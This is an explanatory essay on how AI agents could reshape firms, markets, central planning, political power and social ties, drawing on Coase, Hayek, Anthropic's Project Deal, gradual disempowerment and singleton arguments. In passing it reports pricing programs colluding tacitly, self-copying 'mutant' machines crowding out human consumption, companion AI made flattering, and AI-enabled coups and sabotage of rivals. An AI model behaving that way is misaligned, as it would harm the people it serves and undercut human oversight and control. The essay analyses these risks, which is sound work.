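A furniture maker could hire a different carpenter for every chair, at that day's price. In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) argued that companies employ people instead because using a market is costly. Someone has to find out the prices, negotiate terms and write a contract for each job. Economists call these costs *transaction costs*. An employer avoids many of them by hiring a carpenter for a year and telling her what to make. But managing people also costs money, and tends to cost more per job as a company grows. A company therefore expands until handling one more job itself costs as much as paying an outsider to do it.

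Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that transaction costs are often the cost of human labour, which AI agents could replace very cheaply. They expect big changes in what companies make themselves and what they buy, but don't predict whether companies will grow or shrink.

Coase argued that companies do work themselves when managing it costs less than arranging it through the market. His reasoning doesn't settle whether AI will make companies larger or smaller, because AI lowers both costs. Suppose a job costs $80 to manage inside a company and $100 to arrange outside it. If AI cuts the inside cost to $40 and the outside cost to $10, the company will buy the work from outside. It will keep the work if the inside cost falls to $10 and the outside cost falls only to $40.

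Companies might grow far larger with AI workers, because the limits on their growth seem to come from human weaknesses. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) mentions that people communicate slowly, know more than they can put into words and mostly dislike work, so someone has to watch them. AI workers could share information almost instantly, and their designers could try to build them without any wish to slack off.

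The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *What fully automated firms will look like* that companies could copy and merge AI workers and managers. Today, a chain with 5,000 shops needs 5,000 good managers, who are hard to find. If the managers were programs, the chain could use copies of its best one in every shop. Patel is only "25% sure" that his description is roughly right.

Copying an AI manager favours giant companies only if their rivals can't get the same one. If an AI developer rents it to anyone who pays, a single shop can have it too. A giant would keep its advantage if it had trained the manager on its own records. Hadfield and Koh describe how this advantage could keep growing, as AI workers produce data that improve every copy in the company. They expect AI to keep learning from more data than people can use, but how long the gains would last is unknown.

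In a formal model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, companies can merge or split up. As AI makes it cheaper to keep many kinds of expertise in one company, and as the same expertise becomes useful in more industries, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised companies to a few giants that each operate in many industries. This switch follows from the model's assumptions, but nobody has shown that real costs will fall far enough to cause it. Even if they do, customers might not suffer, because several giants could compete in the same market.

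Management may also change before manual work does. The fictional history *Looking back from 2041* describes companies with a human board and human manual workers but almost no human managers.

### Prices and planning

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. In one of his examples, a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users everywhere economise, although few of them know about the mine.

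In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens two obstacles to central control. It can turn knowledge that used to stay in people's heads into data, and it lets a head office process far more data. For example, a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now work out such things from sales records.

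They support the argument with a model of a headquarters and *N* local managers, who might each run a café. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with headquarters. Central ownership weakens that incentive but allows headquarters to coordinate the cafés. Suppose coordination multiplies the value of extra effort by *λ*, a manager on her own could achieve a share *α* of the uncoordinated value, and headquarters can handle *K* cafés. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when

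*λ* > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and *α* is 0.2. If headquarters can handle only 25 cafés, central ownership does better in the model if coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than 4.8. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough. Central ownership may also do better below these figures, since the formula gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. All this assumes that headquarters can obtain the managers' local knowledge. If managers can't pass it on, local ownership does better in the model, as Hayek would have expected.

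Some companies centralised their decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider this consistent with their model. The rise is weak evidence about AI, because much of it came before modern AI and investors were also buying up small chains and merging them. But it does suggest that better information can help big companies more than small ones.

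A giant retailer is still much easier to plan than a whole economy, because it can look up the market price of everything it buys. Hayek also thought that some knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", a remark Daron Acemoglu quotes in *Would AI-enabled communism work?* (Khaleej Times). A family may not know what a bigger flat is worth to it until it has to give up something else to pay for one. Other people have reasons to keep quiet about what they know, such as a factory manager who can expect a higher target next year if she admits that she could produce more. Better sensors and cleverer analysis would help a planner estimate what the factory could produce, but would help much less in finding out what the flat is worth to the family.

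AI would also make the economy harder to plan. Today's computers might have planned the economy of 1950 far better than officials did, but a planner today faces an economy full of other computers. A planner with 1% of the computing power can't simulate everything the other 99% will do, and the owners of those machines may profit from outwitting it. AIXI has a related problem, because its hypotheses leave out agents like itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig touch on the planning problem when they note that machines multiply the situations a plan or contract has to cover.

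This objection is strong when a planner must predict independent agents as clever as itself. It is weaker when only totals matter, since a bakery can forecast its bread sales without modelling each customer. It is weakest when the planner owns the other machines, because it can then give them orders and read their memories. Even then, distance would limit central control. A rover on Mars has to avoid rocks by itself because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive.

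A single plan for a whole economy of independent, clever agents looks unlikely to work well. But as a reader of the Cosmos Institute's blog points out, arguments against total planning don't rule out an economy far more centralised than today's.

Something like prices would probably remain even if the whole economy were planned. To use steel well, a planner has to compare what another tonne would add to bridges with what it would add to ships. That comparison puts a value on steel, which guides its use as a price would, even if nobody buys or sells it.

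### Markets run by AI agents

Some good market designs are rare because they require too much work from participants. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to match two groups, such as workers and employers. Each worker applies to her favourite employer. Employers provisionally keep the applicants they like best and reject the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until every worker has either been kept or run out of employers. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. But few people could rank 1,000 jobs, as the method might require in a large market. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could produce the ranking from a written description of what the person wants.

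AI agents can already handle simple trades. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each described what they wanted to buy and sell, and received $100 to spend. Agents based on the company's Claude models then bargained for a week in December 2025 without consulting the employees again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one its buyer already had. The employees then exchanged the goods.

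Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The stronger model got $65 for a broken bicycle that the weaker model sold to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference.

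People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice that they got worse prices. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for the stronger model's deals and 4.06 for the weaker model's. They were volunteers trading spare belongings with colleagues, so they may not have cared about a few dollars. But the price gap suggests that better agents could transfer money to their owners without making anything more valuable.

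Agents can also misjudge what their owners want. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI copies of people search for partners on their behalf. The copies can search infinitely many candidates, but each represents its owner slightly inaccurately. If enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on their copies. The result is theoretical, and an agent that learned from its owner's reactions might do better than a fixed copy.

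AI can also make markets worse by reducing the effort needed to take part in them. If it lets every job seeker apply for 200 jobs instead of 10, employers receive 20 times as many applications but have no more jobs to offer. They also can no longer treat an application as a sign that the applicant is especially interested. Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to respond with fees and limits, which would bring back some of the difficulty that AI had removed.

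Large differences in price for the same product remained after the internet arrived, though many economists had expected them to disappear. Sellers may also find new ways to confuse AI shoppers. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, as well as evidence from German petrol stations, where such programs arrived in 2017.

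### Contracts, courts and safeguards

Bargaining can fail even between very clever AI agents. Suppose a seller would accept $50 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $70, so a sale would create a gain of $20. If each uses an agent to bargain, each may want a stubborn one, because it can win a larger share of the gain. But if both agents insist on $15, there is no sale. Hadfield and Koh warn that owners could destroy a lot of value by making their agents ever more stubborn.

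Software agents could read each other's code, which would give them a way to trust each other that people don't have. In a model from 2004, a program can follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise betray it." Two such programs cooperate even if they meet only once, and neither owner gains by switching to a program that betrays. Such programs could replace some contracts, but each agent would need proof that the code it reads is the code the other one runs.

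More intelligent AI agents might make fewer mistakes, but when one causes harm, someone still has to compensate the victims. One option that Hadfield and Koh discuss is to register every agent to a person or company that is responsible for whatever it does. Owners may object that they couldn't have foreseen or prevented the harm. Another option is to make agents legal persons, as companies are, with assets that a court could seize.

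Agents also add transaction costs. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists delays, model errors, failed protocols, gaps in audit records and the burden of human intervention. Transaction costs could therefore fall a long way without reaching zero.

Large numbers of fast agents can also fail together, especially if they are copies that make the same mistakes. Automated trading probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped about $1 trillion off share values in roughly 15 minutes. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "sandbox economy", a set of digital markets where agents trade with one another behind a partial barrier. For example, agents might use their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. The barrier is only partial because nobody outside could benefit from a fully sealed sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues expect that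 without such a design, an agent economy will develop by accident, with little to stop a crash from spreading.

They also suggest giving every user's agent the same budget to bid for shared resources, such as computing power. Ideally, nobody would then prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. But although Anthropic's participants all began with $100, those with better agents got better prices. Equal budgets therefore don't give people equal bargaining power unless their agents are about equally good. No experiment or formal model yet shows that the whole scheme would work.

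In a model by Ely and Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh also describe, machines can make either goods for people or more machines, and a few "mutants" copy themselves faster than the rest. If buyers can't perfectly tell the mutants apart, the mutants take over in every stable outcome, and human consumption falls to zero. Prices fail because buyers lack information about the machines, so inspecting the machines could help more than making them or their buyers smarter. The model shows that a market wouldn't necessarily correct the problem, but it doesn't show that real machines would behave this way.

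### Thinking as a cheap commodity

Markets could change a great deal even if AI never got any better than it is now, because the computing cost of a fixed AI task may keep falling about fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a task costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. Even if the trend lasted only five years, the task would become about 1,000 times cheaper. These figures are extrapolated from recent trends, and the researchers warn that they could be well off.

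In what has been called *Cognitive Industrialization*, much mental work would become a commodity, so buyers could switch suppliers as easily as they switch brands of flour. A small company could then afford analysis that only a large one can buy today, which weakens the argument that AI must favour large companies. Companies could still profit from whatever stayed scarce, such as private data or a trusted name.

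Contests are an important exception because each side needs to be better than its opponent. Once a good translation of a manual is cheap, a better one adds little, but a company defending its computers has to outdo attackers who can also buy cheaper AI. Genewein and colleagues expect both attackers and defenders to use much more AI. The same could happen in lawsuits and negotiations, where total spending might not fall. In those fields, large companies could keep an advantage by paying for the best models and running them for longer.

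### Forms of AI society

Genewein and colleagues describe three forms that a society of superintelligent AIs might take, but they don't claim to know which is likely. One is a huge collective of nearly identical systems that share everything they learn and cooperate closely. Another is a shifting population of very different specialists that compete and trade as if in a market.

Coase asked why some work is organized within firms rather than through markets, and the same question applies to AIs. If copies of an AI can share knowledge with almost no effort and have the same goals, they have little need to trade with one another, and together they resemble a single giant company. But copies that specialize in different work for long enough may develop different goals, and then they resemble a market. An AI society could therefore combine close cooperation within groups with trade between them.

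The third form comes from a 2012 paper by Marcus Hutter, who imagined digital minds living in a virtual world that they keep improving. Death might matter little, because a mind could return from a backup. The minds would still depend on the physical world for more computing power, and as they sped up, that world would seem to slow down. At 1,000 times human speed, a month's wait for new chips would feel like more than 80 years. The minds might therefore mostly experience waiting for hardware, even if people outside saw an intelligence explosion.

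*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a related society in much more detail. Hanson assumed that engineers would learn to scan human brains and run them as software before they built human-level AI in any other way. These emulations, or "ems", would think like people, so he could apply ordinary economics to them. He expected employers to make vast numbers of copies of a few hundred very productive people, until competition pushed an em's pay close to the cost of running it. Copies of the same person would form clans whose members trusted one another, making each clan something between a uniform collective and a market of strangers.

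Hanson's conclusion about pay, like Restrepo's limit on wages, follows from supply and demand and could apply to other kinds of AI too. Much of his account of daily life depends on ems having human minds, and looks less relevant now that language models, which aren't scans of anyone's brain, do so much mental work.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect billions of people and even more AI agents to form mixed groups, with intelligence growing "like a city". They reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself until it far surpasses everything else. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came more from language, writing and institutions than from better brains. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy.

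Some of their evidence comes from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out something like a debate between people with different views when they work on hard problems. The models were trained only to get the right answers, not to argue with themselves. The researchers strengthened this pattern and concluded that it explains the models' greater accuracy.

This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but it doesn't show that a society of separate agents will beat a single system, because the whole debate took place within one model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite 2025 studies in which groups of AI agents often did no better than one strong agent, and sometimes did worse. People also work in groups partly because no one can know or remember everything, and that limit would matter less for a machine with an enormous memory. The essay's forecast is therefore more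 speculative than its claim about reasoning.

Evans and colleagues want developers to put as much effort into institutions for AI agents as into the agents themselves. Their example is a courtroom, which works because the judge, lawyers and jury have fixed roles, whoever fills them. Such roles would be useful in any of these societies except perhaps a perfectly uniform one. But a single company could own every agent, even in a large and varied society.

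## How political power and social ties could change

A company that owned every agent would have power as well as profits. Today even the largest company needs people to work for it and buy from it, and even a dictator needs soldiers and tax collectors who obey. These needs give ordinary people influence. If machines met the same needs, people would lose this source of influence and have to rely on law, habit and the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

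### Why the powerful have shared power

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why ruling elites ever let other people vote. Three explanations stand out. Rulers needed willing soldiers and taxpayers for large wars, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. Industry needed educated workers, who could then demand more. And where economic growth made societies more equal, the rich had less to fear from poor voters. Fear of armed rebellion seems to explain less, since countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic.

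Machines that could fight and work would remove the first two reasons, and greater inequality would weaken the third. Suppose a government collects $100 in tax, $80 of it from people's work. A strike that halves the work costs the government $40. If AI companies later pay $95 of the $100 and only $5 comes from people's work, the same strike costs it $2.50.

History only partly fits this argument. As von Knebel admits, a factory owner who supported public schools might have waited decades for the benefit, and would have shared it with every competitor. Democracies have also survived long periods of peace, so rights can outlast the reasons for granting them. This may be partly because democracy works well. One study found that countries became about 20% richer per person after adopting it, and free debate can correct a government's mistakes. But an autocrat with good enough AI might be able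 to find those mistakes without free debate.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any AI trying to take it. Companies would replace workers, and then managers, with AI because competitors that did so would have lower costs. People would lose their wages, and with them much of their say over what companies produce.

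AI makes more and more of what people read and watch, and supplies some of their companions. Until now, beliefs that stopped their followers from working or looking after themselves tended to die out. Once machines do the work, such beliefs can spread without harming the economy. Politicians may still officially make the decisions while AI advises them, drafts laws and carries them out.

Changes in the economy, politics and culture make one another harder to resist. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising. Friendlier laws and public attitudes then let them replace more people, which raises their profits again. A government that depends on taxing those profits has little reason to object. Voters might demand protection for human jobs, but AI would produce much of the news and entertainment that shapes their opinions.

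In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that all the feedback in this account runs in one direction. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it long before it could do so. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from it, not only from the technology.

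This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. A strike works only while employers need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where influence comes from, people will have more bargaining power before automation than after it, so resistance is more likely to succeed if it starts early.

### The comparison with oil states

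Some governments already get much of their revenue from oil rather than from their citizens' work, including about 75% in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway. Many countries that depend on natural resources do little for their people, which economists call the resource curse. The *intelligence curse* is the fear that AI could have the same effect. A government funded by taxes on AI companies gains no revenue by training workers or keeping them healthy. The effect could be stronger than with oil, because an oil state still needs people to drill, administer and fight, and has to prepare for the oil to run out.

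But oil states differ widely. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Each country had had the same ruler since the 1970s. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt. If AI can find dissenters early and armed drones can stop them, rulers would have less reason to do so.

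Norway is a more hopeful example. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for every citizen. But Norway already had a stable democracy and honest officials when it found oil, and few countries have both ahead of AI. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied only 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, so most rich countries are still far from relying on companies for revenue as an oil state relies on oil. They have time to set rules for sharing AI income while most of their revenue still comes from people.

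### Property, votes and personal AI

Critics of the disempowerment argument point out that people could lose their wages without losing everything. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, competition between unlimited copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left.

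The balance of economic power between people and AI systems depends on who may own property. Suppose people own 99% of all capital and AI systems own 1%, both earn 10% a year, and people spend half of their return while the AI systems reinvest everything. The AI systems will lawfully own half of all capital after about 99 years. A law against AI ownership would prevent this. However, some legal scholars want AI systems to hold property and make contracts, because a system with something to lose has a reason to keep the peace. These aims conflict, since owning property could also let AI systems become wealthier than people.

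Most people own little capital, so even with secure property rights, the reply is much stronger for a small group than for everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this and considers extreme concentration of power about ten times as likely as the disempowerment of all humans by AI that does what its makers intend. The people who run leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a response.

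People without capital would still have votes. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) observe that nearly every rich country already supports large groups whose labour earns little, especially the elderly. Such support need not end. But today's workers expect to need pensions themselves, and after full automation the people paying for everyone else might never expect to need help.

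Trammell and Ho therefore compare proposals by how much control they give people over the machines as well as over the money:

| Proposal | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Gifts from the rich | Nothing |
| Basic income | Their payments, and the government through their votes |
| State investment fund | The fund's shares, through the government |
| Personal shares | Their own shares and any votes attached to them |
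| Personal shares with "kill switches" | Their own shares, and a device that stops some of the machines |

The option in the last row would restore something like the right to strike, because citizens could switch off capital as workers can now withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho include it mainly to illustrate the principle. The obvious danger is that a thief or a foreign army could use the switches too.

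Another proposal is to give everyone an AI that represents them faithfully, explains their interests and argues for them in politics. This would probably help, but companies and governments would have AI too, and could afford more of it. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people with weaker agents got worse prices and didn't seem to notice. Today, a citizen suing a large company can hope to find a lawyer as clever as the company's. That may no longer be possible if the quality of legal reasoning depends on how much computing power each side can buy. A million citizens' agents would also have to negotiate before they could act together, because they represent people with different goals, whereas a company's agents all share one goal.

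One reader of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects people to lose power even if AI takes over peacefully, but argues that this isn't necessarily bad. The reader points out that European aristocrats lost power in the industrial revolution, yet many lived better afterwards than their ancestors had. The comparison works only if the law still protects people once they can no longer enforce it. The aristocrats also lost power to other human beings, who had similar needs for food, land and clean air, which AI may not have.

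### One ruler or many

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses *singleton* to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. It may contain many independent groups, as a liberal state does.

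Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually. Human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, and a singleton could end arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. But this trend doesn't show that a singleton will form, because nation states have always had neighbours. The main danger is that a bad singleton would have no rivals, so its people couldn't leave or copy a more successful neighbour, as people can when a single country ruins its economy.

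A small group might use advanced AI to seize power. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and colleagues, considers AI that surpasses the best experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. It names heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters, and warns that even established democracies are at risk. A coup today needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot, and machines that follow orders would remove that safeguard.

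In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs an AI company, worries about AI being used for armed drones, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and superhuman strategic advice. He includes AI companies among those who might misuse these tools. He would forbid even democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and he wants more than a handful of people to have to agree before a drone army can act.

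Others expect a lasting balance, in which many governments, companies and AI systems hold one another back. Amodei thinks only comparably powerful AI can defend against powerful AI, so a balance requires several groups to have it. But a balance between governments doesn't guarantee freedom within their countries. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three superstates hold one another in check while each oppresses its own population. For ordinary people, whether anyone can remove the leaders of these powers may matter more than how many powers there are.

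### How a ceiling affects an early lead

Whether one power or many come out on top depends partly on how much room AI has to improve. If two developers follow the same path one year apart, the follower eventually reaches any ceiling that the leader reaches. Suppose AI improves ninefold a year at first, as in the earlier example of automated research, and slows down in the usual way as it approaches a ceiling. If the leader starts at 1% of the ceiling, the race goes like this:

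| Year | Leader, share of ceiling | Follower, share of ceiling | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 8.9 times |
| 1 | 8% | 1% | 8.3 times |
| 2 | 45% | 8% | 5.4 times |
| 3 | 88% | 45% | 2 times |
| 4 | 98.5% | 88% | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 99.8% | 98.5% | 1.01 times |

After five years, the one-year lead gives almost no advantage. If the ceiling were a million times as high, the advantage would stay near ninefold for about six more years. With no ceiling, it would stay at that level for as long as both kept improving at that rate.

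A leading developer's advantage grows only if progress speeds up as AI gets better. In the equation for self-improvement with *r* = 2, a developer with a one-year lead is 1.2 times as far along as the follower in year 5, and 11 times as far along shortly before the end of year 10. Amodei calls this a runaway advantage and wants to ensure that no authoritarian country gains it first. A distant limit on intelligence allows such a lead to grow but doesn't cause it. If better AI hardly speeds up research, or if the follower can copy the leader's ideas, the follower can catch up even when the limit is far off.

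A low limit on intelligence doesn't guarantee a balance of power either. In the table, the leader has at least twice the follower's capability for about three years. Bostrom points out that a group with a decisive lead could use it to stop others from catching up, for example by sabotaging their computers or seizing the factories that make chips. Even when both sides have equally good programs, the side with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies.

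How much political power AI can confer depends on whether there is a limit to how well it can do the tasks that decide conflicts. Someone who uses a cipher that Shannon proved unbreakable and protects the key can keep messages secret even from eavesdroppers with better AI. Nuclear weapons may protect weaker countries in a similar way, because a few surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack. Amodei doubts that this protection would last, because advanced AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Nobody knows whether it could, so better AI may overcome some kinds of weapon and not others, even if general intelligence has no ceiling within reach.

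### Institutions that might never end

Bostrom suggested in 2005 that surveillance and other security technology might keep a singleton stable forever. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued more fully in 2022 that advanced AI could make institutions last extremely long. Human institutions change partly because their founders die and their successors want different things. An AI doesn't have to age, and its owners can keep exact copies of it, so they can preserve its goals or let the original AI judge whether later decisions respect them. If such systems also run the police and the army, the institution doesn't need any human successor to agree with its goals.

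The strongest step in this argument is that copying can protect a constitution from damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage every year, and a yearly check restores all copies to whatever the majority contains. With three copies, a majority would be damaged in the same year about once every 3,400 years. With 11 copies, this would happen about once every two billion years. Both figures assume that damage to one copy doesn't make damage to the others more likely.

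The later steps are less certain. The wording of a constitution can stay the same for centuries while judges change what it means. Consulting the original AI helps, but it may have to rule on situations that nobody imagined when it was built, such as the rights of a new kind of mind. Copies could also share a fault, so a majority vote wouldn't reveal it. The founders would first have to build AI that reliably does what they want, which nobody yet knows how to do.

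The institution must also survive other threats, including war, rebellion and internal disagreement. With a 0.1% risk of collapse each year, it has an even chance of lasting about 700 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its average risk of collapse from all causes must stay below about one in 1.4 million a year. No institution has existed long enough to show that such a low risk is possible.

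An institution could more plausibly become permanent if AI capability has a ceiling, because once it had the best possible AI, no rebel could surprise it with a better one. If AI can always improve, the institution must either stop everyone from improving it or rely on older systems to supervise newer, more capable ones. People who expect both unlimited intelligence and permanent institutions therefore have to explain how an institution could do either.

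Some people who take the idea of permanent institutions seriously admit that the case for it is weak. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls it one of the least secure parts of its argument that this century matters more than any other, and describes its main discussion of the subject as "pretty hand-wavy". Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists other ways this century's choices might have permanent effects, including the settlement of space and the first immortal beings, but without much confidence that these things will happen. Institutions could still do serious harm without lasting forever, for example if police who never slept kept a dictatorship in power for 300 years.

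### Expertise, company and purpose

Many social ties also depend on people needing one another. Patients need doctors, beginners need teachers, and friends ask one another for advice. AI can weaken these ties without being far more intelligent than people, because an AI companion only has to be patient, pleasant and always available. Much of this could therefore happen even if Chollet is right that human reasoning is close to its limit.

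Amodei reports that many people find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist. During a difficult pregnancy, his sister thought Claude had a better bedside manner than the people caring for her, and it was better at working out what was wrong. Amodei's company sells Claude, so his family's experience is weak evidence. But an AI can easily be more patient than an exhausted doctor who has ten minutes per patient, and someone who gets good answers at home has less reason to call a friend.

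AI advice that helps each time could still do harm over the years. Amodei imagines people whose AI watches everything they do and tells them what to say, so that their lives go well but they have little freedom and nothing to be proud of. A company that earns more when customers talk to its AI for longer has a reason to make it flattering. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expresses the hope that people who use such products badly will visibly do worse, and that others will learn from their example. Such learning may work for a habit that ruins someone's life within a year, but less well for one that makes everybody slightly lonelier. People may also reject AI just because they feel it is being forced on them, and Jedlička expects this reaction to influence how far AI spreads.

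Expertise would lose much of its market value but would still be useful. A patient who knows some medicine can ask better questions and notice when an answer makes no sense. If young people stop learning medicine because AI does it better, fewer of them will be able to check the AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect investment in human skills to fall. Skipping years of study might be sensible for each person, even if so many people did it that nobody could judge the machines. Schools would then need a purpose besides preparing people for work, such as teaching citizens to tell when someone is misleading them.

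In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham considers using AI to make people capable of ever harder tasks, so that they stay useful and keep their influence. But Nottingham acknowledges that when human work is well paid, companies have a reason to automate it. Education might therefore delay the loss of economic influence without preventing it.

Status is more durable because it depends on comparison with other people. Millions of people still play chess and admire the champion, although a phone can beat any human player. But status from a job also brings income and authority, which a chess title seldom does. And however rich a society becomes, it can't give everyone high status. People whose status depends on being clever may lose the most. Amodei also fears that AI will first displace people with less intellectual ability and leave them without other work, in which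 case they would lose respect as well as pay.

Amodei thinks people can find purpose in projects and stories they love without being the best at anything, as long as society stops tying self-worth to economic value. Retired people and hobbyists suggest that he is partly right. But many of them still get a sense of purpose from having been needed for decades, and a retired carpenter who builds a cot for a grandchild still knows that it is useful.

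Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) examines what happens when machines make effort pointless outside work too. A robot might teach a child better than the parent could, and a pill might do more for the body than exercise. One of his answers is that people can adopt goals that require their own effort. For example, a helicopter doesn't help a climber who wants to reach the summit on foot. Such goals can be absorbing, but many people also want somebody else to need what they do. Family and friends can meet that want as long as they prefer one another's company to what a machine could provide, and that choice remains theirs however intelligent machines become.

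## Whether to plan as if AI capability will grow without limit

Governments have to plan schools, pensions and laws without knowing where AI capability will level off. A child who starts school in 2027 will probably still be working in the 2070s. One option is to assume that capability will keep growing for as long as the plan lasts. Planners can do this without believing that intelligence has no maximum, because any maximum might lie beyond that period.

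### Reasons to assume open-ended growth

Nobody has shown that reasoning in general has a limit near human level. The limits that physicists and mathematicians have proved are either far above human level or apply only to particular problems, such as breaking a perfect cipher. A planner who counts on an early plateau is relying on conjecture, such as Chollet's view that people are close to the limit.

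Guesses about AI's limits have a poor record. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won, but in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion. More recently, AI caught up with superforecasters sooner than expected. The limits that have lasted, such as Turing's, rest on proofs, while people believed in many of the others because nobody had yet built a machine that could exceed them.

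But Levy's ten-year prediction was right, and optimists have been wrong too. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The record is a reason to expect growth to continue, but it is little help in predicting how fast.

Another reason is that preparing for too little growth may cost more than preparing for too much. Suppose preparations cost a country $10 billion and would prevent $200 billion of damage if AI advanced quickly. The preparations are worth the money if the chance of a quick advance is above 5%.

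In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make a broader case for preparing early. They think AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took five years, a law that spent two years in parliament would come into force after 40 years' worth of change. People would also have to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another, about new weapons, AI-assisted dictatorship, claims to resources in space and the moral standing of digital beings. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave these decisions to future AI.

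Genewein and colleagues likewise think the future may be better described as a series of upheavals than as a single step to a new normal. A government that expects a single step might retrain bookkeepers as laboratory technicians, and robots might take over the laboratories six years later. If several upheavals are coming, the government needs a retraining system it can use repeatedly.

They also warn that uncertainty about exponential growth quickly becomes enormous. If effective compute grows twentyfold a year instead of fivefold, there will be about a million times more of it after ten years. An average forecast may therefore not help a planner much, because the planner needs a policy that works tolerably well across the whole range of outcomes.

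### Where the assumption misleads

People who expect unlimited growth can easily make the mistake of assuming that a much smarter AI could do anything. Genewein and colleagues warn that even a superintelligence might be unable to restore the climate, so a government that stopped cutting emissions in the hope that AI would fix the problem would be making a very risky bet.

Planners who make this assumption could also expect economic gains decades too early if they overlook the time it takes to put new capabilities to use. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. AI shows a similar gap between use and effect. In August 2024, 40% of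 American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

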